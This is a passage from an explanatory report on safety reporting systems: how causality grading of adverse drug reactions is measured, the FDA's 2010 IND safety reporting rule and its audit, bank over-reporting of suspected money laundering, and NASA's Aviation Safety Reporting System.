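Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for chance. If Po is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and Pc the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (Po − Pc) / (1 − Pc).

If raters agree on 70% of cases and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

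Naranjo and colleagues asked two physicians and four pharmacists to grade 63 cases from medical journals. When the raters had only short definitions of definite, probable, possible and doubtful, agreement between pairs of them (measured by kappa) was between about 0.2 and 0.4. Six weeks later the same people graded the same cases with the team's new scale, and kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86. The gain lasted when they were tested four months after that. However, every rater used the scale second, and journal cases tend to be better documented than ordinary ones.

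Later researchers have struggled to reproduce the gain. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites two studies in which raters agreed about as well without the Naranjo scale as with it. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017), a pharmacist and three pharmacy students graded 44 cases from a Brazilian hospital by ten methods. Overall kappa was 0.20 for the Naranjo scale and 0.36 for the WHO-UMC system. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, but both figures are far below those from Toronto.

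A newer questionnaire, the Liverpool tool, has had a similar history. Its developers reported a kappa of 0.60 in one set of cases and, according to *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (2011), 0.43 when seven raters graded 37 published case reports. Mouton and colleagues then tested it in South Africa on 48 suspected reactions. For each case, two of their four raters, chosen at random, used the Liverpool tool, and the other two used the WHO-UMC system. Kappa was 0.27 for the Liverpool tool and 0.61 for the WHO-UMC system. The comparison somewhat favored the WHO-UMC system, because the raters already knew its general approach and had only just learned the Liverpool tool. Even so, the Liverpool tool's detailed flowchart did not produce more agreement than the WHO-UMC system's looser guidance.

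Practicing together may matter more than the choice of method. The three experts in the study by Ha and colleagues all used the WHO-UMC system, but in a first trial their agreement fell short of the standard they had set. After they discussed their differences, kappa reached 0.64 in a second trial and 0.76 in the main set of 337 assessments.

The same study tested four language models from 2025 and early 2026. Their agreement with the experts' majority view ranged from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.64. The best model matched the experts on about 91% of the "unlikely" cases but only 28% of the "possible" ones. People also find the middle of the scale hard, because a "possible" case is by definition one with missing facts or a rival explanation.

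### Agreement between methods

Two methods can also give the same case different grades. In *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, Macedo, Marques and colleagues (2005) had a panel of five experts grade 200 consecutive reports to a regional center in Portugal by the WHO method. A researcher separately graded the same reports with 15 algorithms, including the Naranjo scale. On average, an algorithm agreed with the panel 47% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.26. Agreement was 58% for reports without complications such as other illnesses or other drugs, and 42% for reports with at least one. Most of that difference disappeared after correcting for chance.

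Raw percentages can also overstate agreement. *A study of agreement between the Naranjo algorithm and WHO-UMC criteria* (Belhekar, Taur and Munshi, 2014) applied both methods to 913 reactions at an Indian hospital and found that they disagreed on only 4.9%. But the Naranjo scale had rated 99.2% of the cases "possible", and the WHO-UMC system 93.9%, so chance alone would have produced agreement in about 93% of cases. Kappa, weighted for the size of each disagreement, was just 0.14. Earlier studies cited in the paper found disagreement in 31% to 85% of cases. *Agreement between WHO-UMC causality scale and the Naranjo algorithm for causality assessment* (Shukla, Jhaj and colleagues, 2021) found no agreement between the two methods.

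A systematic review that Mouton and colleagues cite had counted 34 methods of assessing causality by 2008 and divided them into expert judgment, algorithms and Bayesian methods. The WHO-UMC system is a guided form of expert judgment, while the Naranjo scale is an algorithm. A more recent review, *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (2024), found that still no method had gained universal acceptance.

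Only the Bayesian methods produce an actual probability. Suppose a drug causes half of the liver failure cases that begin within weeks of starting it. If all of the cases caused by the drug test negative for hepatitis, and so do half of the others, a negative test raises the odds that the drug is to blame from 1:1 to 2:1, or a probability of about 67%. The starting probability is hard to find, particularly for a side effect nobody has studied. Macedo and colleagues left the Bayesian methods out of their comparison because Portuguese report forms didn't collect the information those methods need.

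### False precision and visible reasons

Varallo and colleagues criticize the weights in these scoring algorithms as arbitrary, reflecting what each designer thought important. A drug with a score of 6 is not necessarily twice as likely to be responsible as one with a score of 3, and nobody can convert either score into a probability.

The scale can give odd results, as it does for the man in the previous section who was hit by a falling branch while taking a blood pressure drug. His injury came after he took the drug, which scores +2. The branch is an obvious alternative cause, which scores −1, and an X-ray of his broken arm adds +1. His total is 2, so the scale rates it "possible" that the drug broke his arm, while a WHO-UMC reviewer could choose "unlikely." Almost every report gets the two points for timing, which helps explain why nearly all the Indian cases were rated possible.

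High agreement would not solve this problem, because raters who agree can all be wrong. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that no definitive test exists for whether a drug caused an event. They compared their raters' grades with a consensus of three experts, but all three had helped develop the scale. Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which has its own grading system, writes that no method has been shown to give a precise and reliable estimate of likelihood, and that grading cannot prove a connection or turn uncertainty into certainty.

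Defenders of grading value it instead because a reviewer's answers to the ten questions leave a record that others can check. If one reviewer gives the woman with liver failure a 6 and another gives her a 4, they can compare their answers, see that they differ on question 5, and look for the hepatitis test. Two doctors who wrote only "probably the drug" and "hard to say" would have more trouble finding out why they disagreed.

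Researchers have used such records to find out which questions depend on judgment. In the Toronto study, the question about other causes produced the most disagreement, and pharmacists were more likely than physicians to answer that they did not know. Mouton and colleagues traced much of the disagreement over the Liverpool tool to a similar question, about how likely it was that an underlying disease was responsible. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (2026) found that a small language model also agreed least with human assessors on this question.

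Mouton and colleagues describe a grade as an expression of the rater's uncertainty rather than a property of the reaction. On that view, disagreement between raters is useful information, and forcing them to agree would hide it. This is a good argument for keeping the individual answers on file, but a much weaker one for relying on the total.

### Reporting first, grading later

For spontaneous reports, grading begins after the report is filed and doesn't affect whether to file it. The facts that determine the grade often take weeks to emerge. In the woman's case, the company's report was due by June 16. If her liver had not recovered by then and the hepatitis result had not come back, the case would have scored only 3 points, for the timing and the blood tests. A WHO-UMC reviewer could have marked it conditional. It became probable only in July. If the rules had required a probable grade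 before filing, the regulator would have learned of the case weeks later, or never if the hospital had lost touch with her.

With a threshold of "probable", such a rule would have excluded 94 of the 200 Portuguese reports (47%), although the expert panel judged only 5 of those unlikely to involve the drug. The panel considered another 59 possible, while 18 were awaiting more information and 12 were unclassifiable. It graded the remaining 106 reports as definite (29) or probable (77).

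Grades help reviewers decide which reports deserve attention. Uppsala Monitoring Centre expects very few reports to qualify as certain, and considers those few especially valuable. Weaker reports also matter, because a signal typically requires more than one case. The Centre's *Clinical assessment* describes how its staff choose combinations of a drug and an event to study more closely, assess the individual reports and search the scientific literature. To judge a series of cases together, they use the criteria for causation that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965, which include the consistency of the evidence and whether larger doses do more harm. Several cases graded "possible" that share the same unusual timing may persuade them more than a single case graded "probable".

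Grading also takes time. Belhekar and colleagues needed about four minutes per case with the WHO-UMC system and ten with the Naranjo scale. At those speeds, grading once each of the nearly two million reports the FDA receives from industry every year would take roughly 140,000 hours with the WHO-UMC system, or 340,000 with the Naranjo scale.

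## How US drug trials produced too many reports

A suspicion trigger can also fail by producing more reports than anyone can use. This happened in US trials of experimental drugs, where companies reported almost any serious illness unless they could prove the drug had nothing to do with it.

### "Cannot be ruled out"

To test a new drug on people in the United States, a company files an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the FDA. The company is called the trial's sponsor, and the doctors who run the trial at each site are called investigators. If a participant suffers a serious and unexpected event that the drug may have caused, the sponsor must send an expedited report to the FDA and to every investigator using the drug. Investigators also send reports to the ethics committees that oversee their research, so one needless report can waste many people's time.

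In 1997 the FDA advised sponsors to report such events when they had reason to suspect a causal relationship, and explained that this meant a relationship that "cannot be ruled out." *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials* describes the agency's 2003 proposal to write that phrase into its regulations.

Read literally, the phrase covers nearly everything. Suppose a 70-year-old in a cancer trial dies of pneumonia. Cancer and its standard treatments weaken the immune system, and many patients die this way without taking an experimental drug. But nobody can prove the drug played no part, so the sponsor has to report the death.

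Almost everyone who commented on the proposed definition opposed it, according to FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements* (2010), which contains the final rule and the agency's replies. Commenters argued that no event could be completely ruled out, and that extra reports would make real signals harder to detect. They also said that staff would spend their time investigating false leads, and that overloaded ethics committees might become less vigilant.

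They also worried about blinding, the practice of concealing whether each participant receives the drug, a placebo or another treatment. To report a case, a sponsor usually has to find out which treatment the participant received. If sponsors did that for nearly every serious illness, the people running the trial could learn enough to bias its results. One commenter feared that sponsors would avoid the problem by excluding very sick patients, which would make the results apply to fewer people. Only three comments supported the definition, on the grounds that it was inclusive and cautious.

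The FDA dropped the proposal. It acknowledged that sponsors were already sending expedited reports of illnesses that were common among participants or might be due to their underlying disease, even when there was little reason to think the drug had caused them.

### What the 2010 rule requires

The final rule, 21 CFR 312.32, took effect in March 2011, and the FDA expected full compliance by that September. It keeps the words "reasonable possibility," but defines them as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship between the drug and the adverse event." The current text, in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, gives three examples of sufficient evidence:

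| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| A single case of an uncommon event that is strongly associated with drugs | Liver injury, or Stevens-Johnson syndrome (a severe skin reaction) |
| One or more cases of an event that is not usually associated with drugs but is rare among the people taking this one | Tendon rupture |
| A comparison showing that an event is more frequent in the group taking the drug than in a control group | An excess of a complication of the disease under study |

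Sponsors must also report a clinically important increase in the rate of a serious reaction they already knew about, and results from animal tests or other studies that suggest a significant risk to people. They have 15 days to report after determining that the information qualifies. For an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction, they have seven days after first hearing of it.

The FDA said it had only clarified, not changed, the degree of certainty it required. But slides from CTTI (2021), a partnership that works to improve clinical trials, describe the rule as setting a higher threshold. Both descriptions are understandable, because the old regulation also used the phrase "reasonable possibility", but the FDA had interpreted it broadly in its own advice.

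Sponsors generally don't file an expedited report on each occurrence of an outcome that the trial exists to measure. If a trial compares how many people die with and without a heart drug, the sponsor reports the deaths as the trial's protocol describes. But a death from anaphylaxis still requires an expedited report, because there is an obvious reason to suspect the drug.

The FDA encourages sponsors to list other common illnesses in advance and monitor them as a group. For a long osteoporosis trial in elderly people, it considers heart attacks a reasonable choice for the list, but not acute narrow-angle glaucoma, a sudden eye condition that is fairly rare even at that age. *Identifying Anticipated Events of Future Clinical Trials* describes using the placebo groups of completed trials to identify these illnesses.

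One commenter called such arrangements a loophole for under-reporting. The FDA replied that sponsors would be more vigilant about events they had identified in advance. That is plausible only if sponsors make the comparisons.

### Single cases and pooled counts

Bayes' rule shows why the FDA treats common and rare events differently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a drug raises the yearly rate of heart attacks among elderly participants from 2% to 3%. A heart attack in one participant taking the drug is only 1.5 times as likely if the drug has this effect as if it doesn't, so the probability of harm rises from 5% to about 7%.

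Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the drug raises the rate of a severe skin reaction from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A single case is 100 times as likely if the drug has this effect, so seeing one raises the probability that it does from 5% to about 84%. The skin reaction deserves an immediate report. The heart attack provides almost no evidence about the drug, and *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011) warned that uninterpretable single reports can distract investigators and the FDA from genuine problems.

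Comparing the number of heart attacks in people who take a drug and people who don't can show whether the drug raises the risk. If 1,000 people take the harmful drug for a year and 1,000 take a placebo, about 30 in the first group and 20 in the second will have a heart attack. That difference is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in five. With 10,000 people in each group, the counts would be about 300 and 200, and chance would almost never produce such a gap. A sponsor may therefore have to combine several trials to detect the added risk.

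One drawback of pooling is that someone has to know who received the drug, although the FDA notes that an independent committee can examine the data while investigators and participants remain blinded. Pooling can also be slow, because a sponsor that compares the groups once a year may discover an excess of heart attacks many months after it began. The 15-day deadline starts only when the sponsor decides that the evidence qualifies, and the rule gives no numerical cut-off for that decision. RAPS's *FDA offers draft guidance on IND safety reporting* describes a 2015 draft guidance that listed factors to weigh, including the size of the difference between the groups.

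### The European rule

The European Union requires expedited reports of suspected unexpected serious adverse reactions (SUSARs) in trials. The deadlines match the American ones, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (Bernaus and Bournissen, 2026). The main difference is that in the US the sponsor decides whether the drug is suspected, though it should consider the investigator's opinion. In the EU a report is due if either of them suspects the drug.

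Suppose an investigator in the osteoporosis trial blames the drug for a participant's heart attack, and the sponsor disagrees. If heart attacks are not among the drug's known reactions, European regulators receive a report of the case. The FDA would ordinarily receive a report only if a later comparison showed that heart attacks were more common among participants taking the drug.

Ball explains in *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide* that EU regulators want every individual case because they worry that the sponsor, or they themselves, might miss a signal. Like the presumption of suspicion for approved medicines, their rule also guards against a sponsor's interest in clearing its own drug. Ball favors the American approach and argues that few events can be attributed to a drug from only one or a few cases. That is correct for common illnesses, but it doesn't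 address the worry that sponsors might judge their own data too generously. BIO, a biotechnology industry group, objected that regulators in different regions would end up with different safety information about the same drug.

### An audit of the reports

Five years after the rule was published, FDA staff checked whether it had worked by examining a random sample of 160 expedited reports from 2015 (Jarow, Casak and colleagues, 2016, *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*). *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) gives the main results.

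More than half of the reports (54%) described reactions already listed as known, so those reactions were not unexpected. Only 38 of the 160 reports met all three criteria: the event was serious, it was unexpected, and there was evidence that the drug caused it. Of those 38, 16 described illnesses that the sponsor could have anticipated in such patients even without the drug. That left 22 informative reports, or 14% of the sample. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly have been between about 9% and 20%.

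The FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year between 2006 and 2014. Its staff had to read about 340 reports a week, and if 14% were informative, fewer than 50 of those were useful. The number of reports rose slightly even after the new rule.

The problem is probably worse in this office than in most others because cancer patients often fall seriously ill for reasons unrelated to an experimental drug. The yearly total also depends on how many trials are under way, so it could hold steady while the number of reports per trial fell. Neither caveat explains why 122 of the 160 reports failed to meet the rule's criteria four years after it took effect.

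The audit attributed the excess reports to differences between countries' rules, the risk of liability, and uncertainty about when a pooled comparison requires a report. A company that has already prepared a report for Europe has little reason to withhold it from the FDA, and if it did, it might have to explain why in court. Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*. Some of the errors start earlier, with investigators, who often classify events as serious when they are not or wrongly attribute them to the drug, according to Byatt, Mileham and colleagues in *Assessing an ASCO Decision Aid for Improving the Accuracy and Attribution*.

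The FDA has kept revising its advice since it issued guidance in 2012. It published a draft on pooled analysis in 2015 and a combined draft in 2021, which it finalized in December 2025 as *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025). The final version recommends methods of pooled analysis that require less unblinding, and adds advice for small drug programs and rare diseases. According to *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators* (Eglovitch, 2025), the final version also gives sponsors more freedom to choose who reviews the pooled data.

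Since April 1, 2026, the FDA has also required commercial sponsors to submit individual trial reports as structured data. Sponsors previously sent PDF files, a practice the agency called "inefficient and labor intensive" (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance*). Structured data will make the reports easier to sort and count, but a report of a single heart attack will still be uninformative.

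### Why banks "cry wolf"

Banks face a similar imbalance of risks. They must tell government agencies about transactions that may involve money laundering, and the agencies use these reports to decide whom to investigate. A bank that fails to report a launderer may have to pay a large fine, while a needless report takes only some staff time. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built the first formal model of how excessive fines push banks into reporting transactions that are less and less suspicious.

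A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let p be the probability that a transaction is money laundering, q the chance that the authorities later discover laundering the bank didn't report, F the fine, and c the cost of filing a report. The bank saves money by reporting when p × q × F is greater than c, or

p > c / (q × F).

The bank's threshold therefore falls as the fine rises. Suppose a report costs $50 to file and the authorities discover 10% of unreported laundering. The bank handles 100 transactions that each have a 50% chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 5% chance, and 100,000 with a 0.05% chance. Investigators have time to check 200 reports and cannot tell which ones the bank found most suspicious.

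| Fine | Bank's threshold | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Cases investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $5,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $50,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 100 | About 18 |
| $5 million | 0.01% | 101,100 | 150 | Fewer than 1 |

Raising the fine from $500 to $5,000 helps, because the bank begins to report its most suspicious customers. With further increases, the bank reports more laundering cases, but also so many innocent transactions that the laundering is harder to find. At $5 million the bank reports everything, and investigators learn no more than they would from a list of its transactions. The bank also has no reason to monitor its customers anymore, since the results wouldn't change what it reports.

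Over-reporting does the most damage when investigators cannot tell strong reports from weak ones, as the bank example assumes. If the bank honestly marked its 100 most suspicious transactions, investigators could start with those and find about 50 cases even at the highest fine.

Takáts found the available evidence consistent with the model. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, also found that in most countries the number of reports had grown while the quality of the information declined, because banks and other businesses feared penalties for not reporting. The Netherlands was an exception, with fewer reports and better information. They attributed this partly to the cooperative relationship between Dutch regulators and businesses, which was less adversarial than the American one. Comparing countries can't isolate the effect of fines, because they also differ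 in many other ways.

Evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This design separates the effect of enforcement from other trends better than a comparison of countries does.

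The Italian result shows that pressure doesn't always make reports worse. This is consistent with the model, which predicts harm from excessive fines. The Italian banks may have been nearer to the top of the table, where more pressure still helps. Inspections also differ from fines because inspectors can criticize a bank for careless reports as well as missing ones.

### What makes a suspicion standard usable

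The "cannot be ruled out" standard sets the required probability at practically zero. The decision rule from the start of this report justifies that threshold only if false reports have no downside.

A usable standard instead requires some positive reason, even a weak one, to suspect a link. Under the FDA's rule, a single case of liver injury can be enough, and sponsors don't have to show that the drug probably caused the event. But the event must be noticeably more likely if the drug is responsible than if it isn't. Sponsors can judge that only if they know how often the event happens without the drug, so the standard works best with examples and background rates for the people in the trial.

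Events that are too common to report one by one still need attention, but in a trial sponsors can compare how often they occur in each group. A looser standard remains reasonable for spontaneous reports, which have no control group and usually come from someone who already suspects the drug.

A clearer standard isn't enough on its own to prevent excessive reporting. The FDA replaced a vague phrase with a definition and examples, but its cancer office still received as many reports as before. Sponsors still risked more by failing to send a report than by sending a useless one. For banks, Takáts suggests lower fines and a charge for each report, but a charge could also discourage reports of the uncertain cases that a suspicion trigger is meant to collect. A regulator could avoid that danger by telling companies which of their reports were useless and checking whether their later reports improve.

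## The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports from pilots and other aviation workers about anything that might have made flying less safe. NASA, the US space agency, runs it with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. The two agencies set it up after a crash that followed a near miss on the same airport approach.

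### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was flying toward Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud and strong wind. A controller cleared it for approach when it was 44 miles away, without giving a minimum altitude. The crew took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. The captain noticed the chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for an earlier part of the route, discussed it with the crew and decided the clearance still allowed 1,800. The plane hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

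The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's responsibilities after a clearance of this kind. Its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) also describes an earlier near miss in October 1974, when another airline's crew made the same mistake on the same approach. They landed safely, then reviewed the chart and realized how low they had been. The airline was United, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996).

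United had started a program that January that let its pilots report safety problems without punishment, and anonymously if they preferred. The crew filed a report through it. United contacted FAA staff at the Dulles tower and asked several other pilots to read the chart, which they all did correctly. The airline decided it didn't need to recommend any changes to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude, but TWA's pilots never received it.

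NASA's histories of ASRS emphasize that United had no way to warn other airlines, but United also had no reports from them. It had one report and several pilots who read the chart correctly, so it could easily conclude that a single crew had slipped up. Similar reports from other airlines would have made that explanation harder to believe. The FAA had also cautioned its controllers in December 1970 that pilots and controllers seemed to misunderstand these clearances, but it cancelled the notice six months later.

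Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report dangerous flight procedures around airports.

### From the regulator to NASA

The FAA opened its own voluntary reporting program in the spring of 1975 and promised not to discipline most people who reported. Most aviation organizations opposed the program, and it failed. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces the distrust of the program partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The program also asked pilots to describe their own violations to the agency that could suspend their licenses.

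The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect and analyze the reports. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and it also wanted the data because researchers at its Ames center in California were studying human error in aviation. They had already begun work on an "any mouse" (anonymous) reporting system modeled on a military one, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. ASRS opened on April 15, 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the program's results.

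The promise of leniency was much the same before and after the move, so leniency alone can't explain why people started to report. NASA's independence is the most likely reason, but the main pilots' and controllers' organizations had also agreed to recommend the program to their members, after the FAA made small concessions such as removing airline names from the database.

### From filing to use

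In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes filing a report after briefly flying into the corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out the part of a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear." No harm resulted, but Accascina thought the same misunderstanding could recur in worse conditions.

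The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current official guidance, invites pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers "or any other person" to report actual or potential safety problems. Elsewhere the FAA says people can report an incident or situation in which they "believe aviation safety was compromised." That belief is enough, even if the event wasn't serious and the reporter can't prove what caused it. The rules for approved medicines are stricter and normally require that something harmful has happened to a patient.

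In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, explains why it has no test of seriousness. The staff had thought many reports trivial until later reports showed that the earlier ones pointed to a real problem. He writes that the staff could no longer say what a trivial report was.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They look first for hazards that need urgent attention and for reports of crimes or accidents, which go to other agencies. They also combine reports of the same event into one record and choose which ones to study in detail. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, although NASA keeps a broad classification of every report.

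If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter. In 1979, about 16% of reports required a conversation, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. Analysts can contact reporters because ASRS is confidential rather than anonymous, so NASA knows who filed a report while analysts are working on it.

The analysts then remove anything that could identify the people or companies involved. The reporter's name and contact details are on a detachable strip, which NASA stamps with the date and returns as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and eventually destroys the original report, after which even NASA can't tell who filed it. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took over.

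When a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends an alert message to an organization with the authority to act, such as an airport or an FAA office, but it can't order anyone to make a change. NASA issues Alert Bulletins for urgent hazards and For Your Information notices for lesser ones, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly teleconference.

Other reports are useful mainly for research and training. Anyone can search the online database, which opened in 2006. NASA also publishes excerpts in a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, which is named after the analysts' telephone calls, according to *Flying*. The August issue, *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), states that NASA does not verify the reports it prints.

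### Limits of the protection

Reporters receive two kinds of protection. The first is use immunity. Under a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

The second is a waiver of penalties. The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as a controller, and it may still record a finding against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions are met:

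| Condition | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | Someone who knowingly broke a rule gets no waiver |
| It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person lacks the competence or qualifications for the job | The most serious cases fall outside the policy |
| The FAA has not found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years | A finding counts against the next waiver even if the FAA waived the penalty |
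| The person sent NASA a report within 10 days | The returned strip proves the date |

The 10 days start from the violation, or from when the person became aware of it or should have. The second starting point matters most to mechanics, whose mistakes may surface long after they finish the work. When the FAA changed the wording, the law firm Shackelford noted that the change could let more mechanics qualify. Air traffic controllers have a separate program with its own terms.

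Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with copies to the FAA, without removing the reporter's name. ASRS therefore deals mostly with near misses and unsafe conditions, while mandatory reporting rules cover accidents.

The waiver used to be much broader. Under the 1976 terms, one timely report protected everyone involved in the incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing this "blanket immunity," which the agency believed kept it from enforcing its rules. The president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association called the plan "a blow against safety and a return to ignorance." The two sides settled on a narrower waiver, which took effect that July.

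The change did not stop people from reporting. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the program's early days and 2,568 in March 1996. Reynard believed that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the program. He also thought that a reporting system might succeed without any waiver, but that use immunity was essential. We can't tell from ASRS whether a system could succeed without a waiver, because ASRS has always offered both protections.

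### Reports and alerts

By April 2026 ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alert messages, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In June it received 11,992 reports. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 48% of them, flight attendants 17%, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, and mechanics 2%.

The number of reports has grown enormously, but the number of alerts has not:

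| Period | Reports per month | Alerts per month | Reports per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of operation, 1976 | 488 | 43 | 11 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 | 246 |
| June 2026 | 11,992 | 35 | 343 |

One possible reason is that the first reporters described long-standing hazards that airports and the FAA then fixed. Another is that more people now report the same event. Analysts may also have become more selective now that they have over 500 new reports to read every working day. The totals can't show which explanation matters most, but they suggest that a report filed today is far less likely to lead to an alert than one filed in 1976.

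Most reports don't lead to an alert, but they may still contribute to research or reveal a pattern later. Sorting reports is the central task at ASRS, and NASA employs specialists to do it, whereas staff at the FDA's cancer office had to read thousands of uninformative reports that companies had sent to protect themselves. Even with these specialists, most ASRS reports receive only a quick reading and a broad classification.

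### Evidence of its effect

The clearest successes are small repairs. In 1979 alerts led one major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in wet weather, and led others to correct charts and improve runway markings. In 2023 Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X after an alert about pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway. The same year the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon, and promised to correct them.

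NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to broader changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. Another is crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share decisions. ASRS's influence on these changes is harder to judge because other researchers and accident investigators were working on the same problems.

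Some hazards persist despite repeated complaints. In the August 2026 bulletin, a controller described a small plane crossing the path of a jet on an instrument approach to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. Neither aircraft was on the controller's radio frequency. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller wrote, and begged somebody to review the procedure.

The number of ASRS reports doesn't show how safe flying is. Like the drug databases, ASRS has no denominator, because it doesn't record how many flights went smoothly or how many similar incidents went unreported. When the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020. They have since passed their earlier level, but neither change shows whether an individual flight became safer.

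The people who report are also not a random sample. Those who fear losing a license have more reason to file, and some groups know the program better. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* acknowledges that people sometimes treat voluntary reports as representative although they are not. The small number of reports from mechanics, for instance, can't show that maintenance is rarely a problem. Reports of deliberate violations are probably especially scarce, since the waiver excludes such violations.

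Some people file reports mainly to protect themselves from penalties. A pilot who may have broken a rule can get a dated receipt with little effort, and can file after every doubtful flight. Under the current waiver, each person must also prove that they filed, so a captain and first officer who made one mistake together have reason to send two reports. NASA doesn't publish figures on how many people file mainly for protection. Such reports may still be informative, because the reporter has to describe what went wrong, but they make the total number of reports a poor measure of how dangerous flying is or how willing people are to report for the public good.

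It is even harder to determine whether ASRS has reduced accidents. NASA wrote in its 1996 anniversary bulletin that ASRS had saved lives "without any doubt," but in the 2026 edition it called the number of accidents prevented "unknowable." The later statement is better. US flying has become much safer since 1974, but AOPA describes how the crash of Flight 514 also led to better communication between pilots and controllers and to systems that warn a crew when the ground is too close. Those changes would have reduced accidents even without ASRS. When an advisory group asked in 1979 whether ASRS had improved safety, aviation organizations named significant benefits, while the FAA's answers were largely negative.

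A large supply of reports also doesn't ensure that anyone analyzes the risk well. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reports a 44% rise that year in the most serious runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. The rise was probably from nine incidents to 13, which could be chance. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found a more basic problem, that the FAA had no integrated approach to analyzing its data on these incursions.

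### Airline programs and CHIRP

Many US airlines now run their own confidential reporting systems, called Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), under agreements with the FAA and usually a pilots' union. The FAA gives reporters limited immunity. An airline can learn from the reports about problems specific to its own routes or training and, unlike NASA, can fix them directly.

These programs have weaknesses that an independent one avoids. Employees may disclose less when their employer receives the reports, and an airline may be tempted to suppress information that would embarrass it or help a competitor. If the airline doesn't share the reports, other airlines can't learn from them, as happened in 1974. Most of the programs therefore send copies of their reports to ASRS.

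Their totals are also hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports about 1,458 events among charter operators, fewer than the year before. The foundation attributes the fall to better safety but plans to watch for "reporting fatigue." Earlier in the year, it had acknowledged that employees might be participating less. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, considered lower participation the more likely explanation because reports to ASRS remained high, at about 11,000 a month.

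Britain adopted the independent model in 1982 with the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme, or CHIRP. An independent charity now has the role that NASA has in the US. NASA also runs a similar system for American railroads.

### Why people report on themselves

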